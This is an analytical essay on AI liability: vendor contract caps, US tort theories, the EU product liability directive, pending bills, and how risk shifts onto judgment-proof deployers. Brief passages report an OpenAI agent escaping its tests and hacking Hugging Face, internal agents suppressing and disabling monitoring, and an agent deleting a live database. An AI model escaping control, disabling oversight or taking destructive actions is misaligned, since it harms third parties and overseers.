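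The terms protect customers least on the newest products. OpenAI accepts no liability for services it labels beta or preview, and warns that they may not have had the same security checks as its other services. It also makes users responsible for what its agentic features do on their behalf and for supervising those features as the task requires. A deployer that gives a preview version of an agent access to important systems would, on the face of the contract, have no recourse against OpenAI if the agent went wrong.

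One clause may encourage care by letting Anthropic suspend a customer's access if it reasonably believes that the service is at risk or that the customer is breaking the rules. Anthropic owes nothing for the resulting losses. A developer that had to compensate every customer for an interruption might hesitate to switch off a model it suspected of being dangerous.

### How common these terms are

The best-known figures on AI contracts come from TermScout, a company that certifies how fair contracts are. Mack, in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, published them in March 2025 through CodeX, Stanford University's centre for legal technology. They compare AI vendors with suppliers of ordinary online software:

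| Contract term | AI vendors | Online software generally |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Promises that the product will match its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

Mack also reports that only 33% of AI vendors indemnify customers against third-party intellectual property claims, so the largest developers offer more protection against these claims than most vendors do.

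Mack describes the sample behind these figures as a selection of contracts from various AI vendors, drawn from a database of thousands of technology agreements, but does not give the number of AI contracts. If that number was small, the gap between 88% and 81% could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the much larger gaps in the promises about documentation and legal compliance. The 88% is the share of vendors that cap their liability at any level, so it does not show how many set the cap at a year's fees. It also gives small and large vendors equal weight.

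The figures do indicate that caps were normal in software long before AI agents, so we need not assume that developers designed them to shift catastrophic risk onto others. A cap of a year's fees is a sensible way to divide the cost of an ordinary outage, but the same clause also applies when the loss is a thousand times the fee.

A judgment-proof deployer has little reason to bargain for a cap on its own liability as the customer, so the low share of contracts with such a cap matters less than it seems.

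Large customers can often negotiate contract terms. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability*, a law firm's article from September 2026, describes separate or higher caps for risks such as intellectual property infringement, breaches of confidentiality, data protection failures and regulatory violations. It suggests leaving each risk with the party that controls it, so the supplier would answer for how it made and tested the product, and the customer for bad data, unauthorised changes and skipped reviews. The article notes that broad disclaimers remain common for standard AI products but are under pressure where AI performs important business functions.

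A cap would have to be enormous to make much difference in a catastrophe. If the deployer in the example negotiated a cap of five times its annual fees, the victims would collect $25 million, or 1.25% of their losses. With a cap of a hundred times the fees, which few suppliers would accept, they would collect $215 million, or just under 11%. If the developer could lose money only through the deployer's recourse, the cap would have to be 300 times the annual fees to reach the $600 million at which taking care becomes financially worthwhile for the developer.

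This is partly because model access can be cheap compared with the damage it could do, and a supplier that accepted the whole risk would have to charge for it. Even if someone took proper care, a fair price for the expected harm alone would add $20 million a year to the bill, ten times what the customer now pays.

### The uncapped indemnities in Anthropic's filing

Some developers accept unlimited liability by contract. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company must submit before it sells shares to the public. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the filing discloses uncapped indemnities. On its face, this contradicts the idea that developers limit their exposure to a year's fees.

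Anthropic's standard terms largely remove the contradiction. Their uncapped indemnity covers only intellectual property claims and has wide exceptions. Anthropic need not pay to the extent that a claim arises from changes the customer made to the output, from data the customer supplied, or from combining the service with technology that Anthropic did not provide. Deployers routinely combine models with other software, so the last exception could remove much of the protection.

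Individual contracts may go further. A large customer could have negotiated an uncapped indemnity for data breaches or even physical harm, and such contracts are usually private. The uncapped indemnities in the filing therefore suggest that customers can get an unlimited promise from a developer when a risk worries them enough, but they are only weak evidence that Anthropic has agreed to pay for a catastrophe.

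Sellers reports that the filing also discloses a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover. The settlement resolved claims against Anthropic itself and did not arise from a promise to a customer. But it shows that copyright, the one category of loss for which developers routinely give uncapped indemnities, can produce losses nearly as large as the accident in the example. A developer that accepts this risk could in principle accept others if it were paid enough to do so.

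Anthropic does not assume that its caps will hold. In September 2026, Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reported, citing Reuters, that Anthropic had warned investors in its prospectus that its contractual limits might not be "enforceable or adequate" for claims over what autonomous agents do. The company explained that its agents can have deep access to customers' systems and run for days with little supervision, and that it is unclear how existing law applies to them.

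"Unenforceable" and "inadequate" describe separate problems. A cap is unenforceable if a court refuses to apply it, for instance because the developer was grossly negligent. An enforceable cap can still be inadequate if an agent harms people who were never customers. The warning shows that Anthropic was unwilling to tell investors that its contracts would protect it, though this isn't evidence that it expects to lose such a case, because companies tend to list every conceivable danger in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by investors.

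## When victims can claim against the developer despite the contract

In the hypothetical $2 billion accident, the contract spares the developer most of the loss only if the victims cannot sue the developer directly. Tort law determines whether they can. In the United States, state courts make most of that law, so the answer can vary by state.

RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, concludes that developers face considerable liability, especially if they neglect leading safety practices, and that states will probably differ on whether developers are liable when someone else misuses a model to cause harm. Ramakrishnan's later *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* examines in detail each way victims could claim against the developer. That work may influence judges, because Ramakrishnan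 is also helping to draft the American Law Institute's guidance on the subject, according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, and courts often follow the institute's summaries of the law.

### Negligence

Ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. The duty of care is usually easy to establish when people are hurt or property is damaged, because anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has to take reasonable care, even toward people with whom they have no contract. But judges make exceptions on policy grounds. Car dealers don't have to check that their customers have valid driving licences, and courts have dismissed many claims against gun makers over shootings. Some people in the AI industry want a similar exception. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur,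 has argued that liability should apply only to specific applications, not to the models underneath them. Ramakrishnan calls a complete exemption indefensible but accepts that courts may have to narrow the duty in many cases of misuse.

A developer can also argue that a criminal who misused its model, rather than the developer, caused the harm. This argument is weak if the developer was careless because its conduct created the risk of that very crime. In 2008 Florida's Supreme Court recognised a duty to secure anthrax against theft by someone who might use it to kill people. But in 1998 a federal appeals court dismissed a claim against a company whose fertiliser went into a bomb, because the fertiliser was as safe as a farmer would expect.

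Like the fertiliser, a general-purpose model has many good uses. But developers test their models for dangerous abilities and publish the results, which makes it hard to call misuse unforeseeable. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

In a contract chain, the deployer's mistakes may matter more than a criminal's acts. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly retrains a copy of a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases. If the retrained model misdiagnoses a patient, the university may be liable, but the developer should not be unless it had reason to expect carelessness. California's Supreme Court took a similar view of physical goods in 2012, when it refused to hold the maker of a non-defective component liable for a defective product another firm built with it.

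Developers will probably describe their models as sound components. After an accident like the one at PocketOS, a claimant could reply that an agent is not sound if it deletes a live database while working on a test copy.

Proving carelessness can also be expensive, because the developer holds most of the evidence. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI rushed a model to market over the objections of safety staff. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly. Ramakrishnan proposes that a flagrant malfunction should be enough to get a case to a jury without other evidence of carelessness, but courts would have to adopt that rule.

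Gabriel Weil, another law professor, argues that if current science cannot predict or prevent some dangerous behaviour, a court cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model at all can be careless. In 2014 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan's argument is strongest for a model whose risks clearly outweigh its benefits. A developer will usually say that its model has large benefits and a small remaining risk, and a jury may agree.

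The victims must then show that the developer's carelessness caused the harm. If the developer skipped a safety test, they have to show that running it would have changed the outcome. Courts often relax this requirement when the evidence of carelessness is strong. It may still be hard to show which model a hacker used. A developer that hosts its model can keep logs, but there may be no record of what a downloaded copy did. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a perverse reason to release their models for download, which is riskier.

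These obstacles must be large to remove the developer's reason to take care. In the example, a careless developer that always had to pay would face $40 million a year in expected damages, and it could avoid that liability by spending $6 million on care. It would therefore take care if it expected to pay for at least 15% of the accidents that would happen if it were careless. If courts excused it from accidents that care would not have prevented, the figure would be 30%.

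Victims who win may still not collect all their damages from the developer. If a jury puts 10% of the blame on the developer in a state with only several liability, the developer owes $200 million. That is less than the $300 million in liability at which taking care is worth the expense under negligence. California keeps joint liability for economic damages, such as medical bills and lost property, but not for pain and suffering.

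### Is an AI model a product?

Product liability gives victims a more direct route up the chain, because every firm that commercially distributes a defective product can be liable for injuries the defect causes. Victims of a bankrupt deployer could sue the integrator or the developer without proving that either was careless in the ordinary sense.

Victims would first have to persuade the court that the model is a product. American courts have not settled whether software is a product or a service. In 2025 a federal trial court in Florida held that Character.AI's chatbot was a product, in a case brought by the mother of a boy who had killed himself. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the ruling remains one trial judge's view. A Missouri appeals court has treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product. In California, a state judge held that social media platforms were not products,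 while a federal judge allowed product claims over some of their features.

Product liability is also less strict than its reputation suggests. Many courts judge a design by weighing its risks against its benefits, which is close to asking whether the developer was careless. This test can still make a victim's case easier to prove. Under California's standard jury instruction, once victims show that the design was a substantial factor in their harm, the defendant must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

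The larger gap is that product liability covers only products that a firm sells or otherwise distributes. If a thief steals a model from a developer's servers and uses it in an attack, the victims have to rely on negligence. The same is true if the harm comes from the developer's own use of the model. A developer that gives a model away without a commercial motive is probably outside product liability too, although many free releases serve some business purpose.

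### Abnormally dangerous activities

In American courts, people who carry out activities such as blasting must pay for the harm they cause, even if they were careful. To decide which activities this rule covers, courts consider whether the activity remains highly dangerous when everyone takes reasonable care, and whether it is in common use. Weil and Renee Henson, a legal scholar, argue for applying the rule to advanced AI. Victims would then not have to show that a precaution was missing.

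AI is in common use, which weakens the comparison with blasting, though a court might treat developing an unusually dangerous model differently from running a chatbot. Ramakrishnan has a broader objection to strict liability for misuse. If a model taught programming so well that one student learned enough to steal from someone's crypto wallet, the developer would have to pay for the theft, although it earns only a fraction of what all the other students gain. It might respond by making the model less useful to everyone.

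If an accident would bankrupt a firm, strict liability also gives it less reason than negligence does to limit the damage. Ramakrishnan notes that this could apply even to the richest developers, since the worst AI disasters could bankrupt them too.

### Software suppliers as agents

Job applicants have taken another route by suing the software company Workday, which supplies screening tools, instead of each employer that used them. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used the tools and was rejected every time. He and three other named applicants say the tools discriminate.

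Agency law usually makes people liable for wrongs committed on their behalf, as when an employer is liable for an employee's careless driving at work. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the job applicants argue that Workday is directly liable as the employers' agent. American employment discrimination laws cover employers' agents as well as employers, and the applicants say Workday is an agent because employers delegated part of their hiring to it.

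The court has let that theory proceed, but only for what Workday's own AI does. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) explains that it does not cover screening on criteria an employer chose. In May 2025 the court allowed the age claim to go forward for applicants nationwide, and in June 2026 it refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). On November 10, Workday opposed a request to run the case as a full class action. The court will hear that request on March 9, 2027, and has not decided whether the tools discriminate.

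The case shows that a supplier can face claims from people its customers dealt with, even if its contracts leave those customers responsible. It also shows that evidence can be split among the firms in a chain. The court refused to order Workday to hand over applicants' data because the data belongs to the employers and Workday is not free to access it.

The theory may not help victims of a catastrophe much, because it depends on the wording of discrimination laws. The family of a patient who died when an AI agent shut down a hospital's power would need a different claim.

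Some scholars would instead treat the AI agent like an employee and make its developer pay for its wrongs. But the developer may not be liable under that approach when an agent strays from its task. If a user sends an agent to buy party supplies and it defrauds a stranger in an unrelated conversation, a court following the employment rules would probably find that the fraud was outside the agent's job. The developer has even less control over a downloaded model, and Ramakrishnan argues that such a model no longer acts on the developer's behalf at all.

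### When nobody is hurt and nothing is broken

For many AI accidents, the most serious obstacle may be the economic loss rule. This rule generally bars people who have no contract with the developer from suing in negligence for lost money unless the accident also injured them or damaged their property. A factory could claim for machinery that a faulty AI agent wrecked and for the resulting loss of profit. A shop that had to close only because its payment system went down usually could not claim for the profit it lost.

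In 2019 California's Supreme Court applied the rule to a gas leak that had forced thousands of people out of a neighbourhood for months. The court did not let local businesses recover their lost trade from the gas company in negligence. Without some such limit, one accident could lead to claims from everyone who did business with a victim, and from everyone who did business with those claimants. There are exceptions, including some cases where the two sides have a special relationship, but strangers across an economy will rarely qualify.

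The rule matters because a software failure can be catastrophic while causing little physical damage. Suppose that $500 million of the invented accident's $2 billion is injury and property damage, and the rest is lost business. Under negligence, liability for $500 million would be enough to make the developer spend the $6 million on care. But if the developer expected victims to win only half the time, it would expect to pay only $250 million for the accident and would not spend the $6 million.

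Ramakrishnan calls the wider gap a "remedial black hole". If a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauded a consumer, existing negligence law might leave the consumer without a claim against anyone. Ramakrishnan proposes giving developers a duty to guard against AI conduct that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. This would help victims of AI fraud more than it would help a shop that closed because of an unintentional error in a coding agent's work.

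### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles several of these questions in the victims' favour. It applies to products that firms place on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026. The previous directive, from 1985, still covers older products.

Under the directive, software counts as a product, and whoever develops a product is its manufacturer. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) reports that the directive's introductory notes expressly treat AI developers as manufacturers. If an integrator builds a defective model into its own product, the injured person can claim against both the integrator and the model's developer. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, also becomes liable as a manufacturer. A deployer that merely uses someone else's system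 is not among the liable parties, so a victim claiming under the directive has to claim against a firm further up the chain instead of the deployer they dealt with.

If a manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can also claim against its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. Distributors and some online platforms become liable if they fail to identify a responsible firm within a month. Free and open-source software is exempt when its supplier developed or supplied it outside any commercial activity.

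Neither contracts nor national law can limit or exclude liability to the injured person. The bar on national limits matters for catastrophes because the 1985 directive let countries cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect, at €70 million or more. Claims over a single faulty model version could have reached such a cap quickly.

Firms liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and a hacker's contribution to the damage does not reduce what the developer owes. A developer that has paid can seek recourse from the other liable firms under national law.

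Under the directive, an integrator that has paid for damage caused by a defective software component cannot recover the money from the supplier if the supplier was a micro or small enterprise when it marketed the component and the integrator waived that right in their contract. Victims can still sue the supplier. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. Linked companies count towards these limits, so a large developer cannot qualify by supplying the model through a tiny subsidiary.

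The new rules also make cases easier to prove. A court can order a developer to disclose evidence once the claim looks plausible. The court must presume a defect if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, unless the developer proves otherwise. This is close to what Ramakrishnan wants American courts to do.

Developers keep some defences. They can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may remove that defence in some cases. A component supplier can also blame the design of the finished product or the integrator's instructions. Developers of opaque models will probably rely on both defences.

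The greatest limit is on who can claim and for what. The directive compensates only natural persons, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and destroyed data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. In the table's example, a defective AI system causes a long power cut and the victims can prove everything else they need.

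| Loss | Can the victim claim under American negligence law? | Can the victim claim under the EU directive? |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital patient's injury | Yes | Yes |
| A household's ruined heating system | Yes | Yes |
| A factory's ruined machinery | Yes | No |
| A shop's lost sales, with no damage | Usually not | No |
| A family's destroyed digital photographs | Courts disagree on whether data is property | Yes |
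| A company's destroyed database | Courts disagree on whether data is property | No |

PocketOS could not have used the directive to recover anything for its deleted database. Businesses in that position have to rely on contracts and on national tort law, which the directive leaves in place.

A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped victims bring claims based on fault. The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so that October.

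### Bills in Congress

Most of the rules discussed so far let victims claim against the developer but leave the liability cap between developer and deployer in place. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal claim against AI developers modelled on product liability. It would also restrict contract terms in which a developer waives or unreasonably limits its liability.

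If a court struck down the cap in the example, the deployer would have full recourse against the developer. The ruling would depend largely on how the court read "unreasonably", since a developer would argue that a cap of a year's fees is normal in software.

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would instead shield developers from some civil claims when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use AI to serve clients. Developers would have to publish information about how their models work and where they fail, and they would still be liable for recklessness. The shield would leave more of the loss with the professional, who may have far less money than the developer. Both bills lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

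Under a law California passed in 2025, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Some harm involves no customer. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from OpenAI's own tests and broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI had no customer whose indemnity could cover the loss.

California sued OpenAI on November 16. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company misled the public and knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state calls the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened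 its safeguards and published independent reports.

Bonta's main theory is public nuisance, a claim that lets a state act against conduct that endangers the community. The state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits from the risky ones. Boone does not list compensation for Hugging Face among the remedies. Public nuisance suits can still be costly. In 2019, three companies agreed to pay $305 million to settle a long-running Californian lead paint case. Florida's own suit over ChatGPT, filed in June 2026, includes public nuisance alongside negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

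American product liability law would not help Hugging Face sue for its own losses, because OpenAI had not supplied the agent to anyone. Negligence law covers a developer's own use of its models, but OpenAI could invoke the economic loss rule if the losses were mainly investigation costs and lost business. The EU directive treats a firm that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer. The directive would not help a company such as Hugging Face, but it could help a person injured by such a system, provided the developer had put the system into commercial use in the EU.

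Developers now use their most powerful models internally, mainly to speed up AI research. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's report in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If one of those agents causes the next accident, OpenAI will again have no customer to share liability for the damages.

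## When both sides of a contract gain from leaving the loss with a weak firm

A firm would normally demand a high price to take on a $2 billion risk, but the deployer in the invented example has no reason to, because it can lose only $15 million however bad the accident is. If victims cannot sue the developer directly, the two firms can agree on terms that benefit both and leave the victims with almost all of the harm.

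### What the firms gain and the victims lose

Suppose victims can collect the full $2 billion from the firms in the chain. The firms then have good reason to spend $6 million a year on care, which halves the annual chance of an accident to 1% and leaves $20 million a year in expected damages. Their total expected cost is $26 million a year.

Now suppose that only the deployer is liable, and that the contract caps what it can recover from the developer at $2 million. An accident costs the two firms $17 million between them. Care would save them only $170,000 a year, so they don't buy it. Their expected joint cost is therefore 2% of $17 million, or $340,000 a year.

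| Yearly cost | Chain fully exposed | Loss left on the deployer, $2 million cap |
|---|---|---|
| Care | $6 million | $0 |
| Damages the firms expect to pay | $20 million | $0.34 million |
| Harm the victims expect to bear | $0 | $39.66 million |
| Total for society | $26 million | $40 million |

The firms gain $25.66 million a year and the victims lose $39.66 million. The $14 million difference is a loss to society, because the firms save $6 million by skipping care that would have prevented $20 million of harm.

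A developer that had been carrying the whole loss would save almost $26 million a year by shifting it to the deployer. The deployer would accept it for any discount above $300,000, its own expected loss. A deployer with billions of dollars would want a discount of at least $20 million, because it would expect to pay that much in damages even if the developer took proper care.

Something like this market has existed for oil. A 1990 American law effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills. Van 't Veld and colleagues recount that a Texas trader then offered to own refiners' oil until it reached their refineries, and to bear the liability risk, for at least 10 cents a barrel. On a cargo of a million barrels that would be $100,000, which could attract a trader with few assets to lose.

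The $25.66 million gain holds only if the firms would run the AI system either way. If the deployer earns $1 million a year from it after paying the $2 million fee, as before, the system brings the two firms at most $3 million a year. Firms fully exposed to the loss would shut it down rather than pay $26 million. Leaving the loss on the deployer keeps the system running for a joint profit of up to $2.66 million. That is less than the gain in the table, but the damage to everyone else is just as large, and society is $37 million a year worse off than if nobody ran the system.

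### Why it usually doesn't matter whom the law makes liable

According to a result economists call the equivalence principle, lawmakers can't improve safety by choosing which firm is liable, because the firms offset that choice by adjusting the price in their contract.

Suppose a deployer has $5 billion. If the law makes the developer liable, the developer spends $6 million on care, expects to pay $20 million in damages and adds $26 million to its yearly fee. If the law makes the deployer liable, the deployer pays the developer $6 million extra for a safer model and expects to pay the $20 million in damages itself. The deployer's expected cost is $26 million in both cases, and the level of care is the same.

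The principle grew out of work on firms and their employees. *Strict Liability in a Principal-Agent Model* (Newman and Wright, 1990) studies an owner who hires a manager to run a hazardous business but cannot watch what the manager does. An owner who has to pay for all the harm will tie the manager's pay to whether an accident happens, in a way that produces the socially best level of care. *The Structure of Penalties in Environmental Enforcement* (Segerson and Tietenberg, 1992) compares fines on a firm with fines on its employee. A fine equal to the harm works equally well on either, because wages pass the cost along. Fining both for the full amount would lead to too much care.

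According to Segerson and Tietenberg, the result holds only if pay can respond to the employee's care and to the firm's own decisions, the fine is the right size, and both sides have enough assets to pay it.

An AI chain may fail the test on pay even if both firms are rich. A deployer that cannot tell a safer model from a less safe one will not pay more for the safer one, so making only the deployer liable would give the developer little reason to take more care. Segerson and Tietenberg find that both sides need to face liability when pay cannot respond to what either side does.

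The requirement that both can pay is the one that fails here. Pommey (2026), in *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers*, points out that the usual models assume the stronger party makes sure the weaker one can pay its share. Unless the law forces it to, the stronger party has no reason to do so. The weaker party's inability to pay lowers the total that the two of them expect to lose, and the stronger party keeps some or all of the saving. In Pommey's model, care never rises and generally falls as more of the penalty lands on the weaker party. (The stronger party hires the weaker one in that model, while an AI deployer pays its developer, but a fee can fall as easily as a wage can rise.)

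In the example, suppose each firm owes only its own share of the $2 billion and has no recourse against the other. If the shares are equal, the developer pays $1 billion and the deployer pays its $15 million. Care then saves them $10.15 million a year, so they buy it. If the developer's share is a quarter, care saves them only $5.15 million a year, which isn't enough for them to buy it. They stop buying care once the developer's share falls below about 29%.

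Firms can also move money away from whichever of them is liable. Pommey considers two partners who both influence safety and may both run out of money. If the regulator puts most of the penalty on one partner, they may agree to let the other keep all the profits. Similarly, if an AI developer collected large fees in advance from a liable deployer, the deployer would have less money left to pay damages, whatever the reason for the fees.

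### Who pays for a safer model

The developer often controls the most important safeguards, such as how it trains and tests the model. If an accident would cost the developer almost nothing, its main financial reason to spend on these safeguards is that customers will pay for a safer model.

A wealthy deployer that had to pay the full $2 billion would pay up to $20 million a year more for a model with half the risk. The safer model costs the developer $6 million, so both would gain from any price increase between those two amounts. The deployer with only $15 million to lose would pay at most $0.15 million more, so the developer would lose money on the safer model and has no reason to build it.

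*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which several competing firms use one developer's AI model. Only those firms bear the cost of accidents, but the developer still invests in safety because it can charge more for a safer model. If a regulator moves part of the existing liability to the developer, fees rise but nobody's profits or spending on safety change, which is the equivalence principle applied to AI. However, Tsoy assumes that the firms always bear their accident costs in full, and leaves out catastrophic risks. The result therefore offers some reassurance about everyday errors but very little about an accident that costs 133 times what the deployer owns.

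The developer may underinvest in safety even when its customers are solvent. In Tsoy's model, the developer negotiates fees with each customer separately and keeps only part of what a safer AI model is worth to them. As a group, the customers would pay for more safety, but they can't do so when each negotiates alone.

This matters when many weak deployers share a model. In the earlier case, one flawed version causes the $2 billion of harm through 100 deployers, each with $15 million. Each would pay up to $150,000 a year for the safer model, or $15 million in total, well above its $6 million cost. If the developer could capture only a quarter of that total, it would collect $3.75 million. The $2 million a year it would save on capped claims would bring its gain to $5.75 million, still just short of the cost. Widespread accidents therefore give the developer a much stronger reason to take care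 than a single enormous one does, though perhaps not a strong enough one.

### Firms that make themselves judgment-proof

So far the deployer has been poor from the start, but a firm can also make itself poor. In *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, Che and Spier (2008) use a hypothetical taxi business to show how.

An entrepreneur has to borrow $300 to buy a medallion, a taxi permit that keeps its value. The business will also bring in $200 in cash. An accident would do $1,000 of harm. Being careful takes $18 worth of the entrepreneur's effort and lowers the chance of an accident from 20% to 10%.

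If the loan is secured on the medallion, the lender gets its $300 back even after an accident, so it charges no interest (the example assumes that a safe loan earns none). The victims get the $200. Since the entrepreneur has $200 to lose, taking care saves $20 on average and is worth the effort.

But the entrepreneur can borrow another $200 against the future cash and spend it straight away. The lender is still safe, but the victims now get nothing. The entrepreneur has nothing left to lose and stops being careful. In Che and Spier's general model, an unregulated firm borrows against everything it will earn and takes no care, even if it could otherwise have paid for the worst accident it might cause.

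Secured debt isn't harmful in itself, though. If the law ranked victims ahead of the lender, the lender would demand $333 back to cover its risk. The entrepreneur would have only $167 at stake, so taking care would save $16.70 but cost $18. Che and Spier therefore propose letting secured loans rank ahead of victims only up to the amount the business needs, which is $300 here. They find this works better than making lenders pay for the unpaid harm.

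The strategy works only if the borrowed cash leaves the company. An earlier draft, by Che and Spier (2005), lists dividends, share buybacks, higher salaries and corporate perks as ways to do this. It also cites the legal scholar Steven Schwarcz's objection that selling future income for cash only swaps one asset for another, and victims can still reach the cash if the firm keeps it.

An AI deployer with $2.5 billion could pay for the accident in the main example. If it borrowed $2.3 billion against its assets and paid the money to its shareholders, victims could collect only $200 million. Care would then save the deployer only $2 million a year, so it would stop spending the $6 million on care. In practice, lenders rarely lend against the whole value of a business, and courts can reverse some payouts that leave a company unable to pay its debts. A deployer with $15 million has little reason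 to do this, since it already has far too little at stake to make care worthwhile.

Che and Spier leave another method, splitting a business into separate firms along the supply chain, to future research. A contract chain can have the same effect without anyone splitting a firm.

### How weak firms underbid solvent ones

Competition can push the risk onto weak firms even if nobody plans it. Suppose a solvent deployer and the $15 million deployer sell the same service. The solvent firm has to cover $26 million a year in care and expected damages, while the weak one has to cover only $0.3 million. The weak firm can charge its customers $25.7 million less a year and make the same profit.

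Van 't Veld and colleagues find that small firms have this advantage even if they are no better than large ones at production or preventing accidents. Investors in a small firm can lose only the little they have put in, so its financing stays cheap when liability rises. They expect competition for customers and capital to make firms exploit this advantage fully. A solvent deployer may have to take less care, put a financially weaker firm between itself and the risk, or give up the business.

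If many weak deployers compete, they pass most of the saving on to customers as lower prices, and the firms may keep little of the $25.66 million. The customers then gain at the expense of strangers.

### When the harm comes back to the firms

Both firms gain from leaving the loss with a weak firm if the harm could far exceed that firm's assets and most of the unpaid harm falls on people who cannot pass its cost back to the firms. Some of that cost may return to the firms through lawsuits against the developer, customers who pay less, or a damaged reputation. The table shows the two firms' joint yearly cost as the share that returns rises. If they take care and bear the full cost of the harm, their joint cost is $26 million a year.

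| Share of the unpaid harm that comes back | Joint cost without care | Joint cost with care |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.34 million | $6.17 million |
| 30% | $12.24 million | $12.12 million |
| 65% | $26.12 million | $19.06 million |
| All | $40 million | $26 million |

The firms start to prefer care once lawsuits make them pay for about 29% of the unpaid harm. But as long as someone takes care, using a weak deployer still saves them money at any share below 100%. At 30%, for instance, they pay about $14 million a year less than a fully exposed chain would. Between those two shares, society loses nothing overall, but the firms gain at the victims' expense.

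How much of the loss returns to an American developer through lawsuits depends on the accident. A claim for physical injury has a fair chance of reaching the developer, but a claim for lost business from someone who has no contract with it usually does not. The contracting parties should therefore gain most from shifting losses when an outage costs other firms money but causes no physical damage.

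The lower costs with care also depend on the firms being able to arrange for that care. If the deployer controls the precaution and the developer cannot check, a weak deployer will skip it, and using such a deployer stops being profitable at a share of about 65%. *Liability and organizational choice* (Brooks, 2002) finds this kind of effect in the oil industry. A nearly insolvent contractor shields the firm that hires it from some liability, but the contractor's poor care can create more liability than the shield removes. Oil companies contracted out less after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill raised their liability. An AI developer that expected to be sued would likewise have reason to supervise its riskiest customers or serve them itself.

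Customers who understand that a service could harm them will pay less for it. If all the victims were such customers, they would pay $39.66 million a year less, and the firms would end up $14 million worse off than if they had accepted full liability. But few customers know that much about the risk. For example, a car-rental business choosing booking software is unlikely to ask which AI agents can delete its records.

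Reputation alone could in principle lead the developer to buy the $6 million of care, because it would do so if an accident cost it $600 million for any reason, which is only 1% of its $60 billion. But the evidence from pollution is discouraging. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies caught breaking environmental rules lost market value, but only about as much as their legal penalties, which leaves little room for a separate loss of reputation. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, confirmed the result and found much the same with newer data.

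If AI followed that pattern, a developer whose legal bill stopped at $2 million would lose little else. AI may be different, because a polluter's customers seldom suffer from its pollution, whereas a fault in a model that hurts one deployer's victims could next hurt any other customer using that model. These studies also measure averages over many violations, and a catastrophe could provoke a much stronger reaction. Even so, a developer's concern for its reputation seems to do little to protect strangers when its customers have nothing to fear.

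Large buyers also limit the practice. If a bank with billions in assets accepted the cap, it would have to pay the victims itself, so the bank and the developer together would still pay $26 million a year. The cap would produce no joint gain, and the bank would refuse it or demand a discount of at least $20 million. Its refusal would not help people harmed through the developer's smaller customers, who still sign the standard terms.

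### Deliberate shifting and ordinary weakness

Some firms in hazardous industries apparently choose arrangements because they reduce liability, though firms that use such arrangements may have other reasons. In the 1990s, a National Science Foundation summary of a research project led by Gordon Rausser described large firms that stop running hazardous processes and buy from outside suppliers instead. Those suppliers typically have little capital, expect to go bankrupt if an accident happens, and gamble on earning enough before then.

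Many AI deployers are financially weak for reasons other than avoiding liability. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers. They rent their models and computing power, so they need few assets of their own, and they sign ordinary liability caps.

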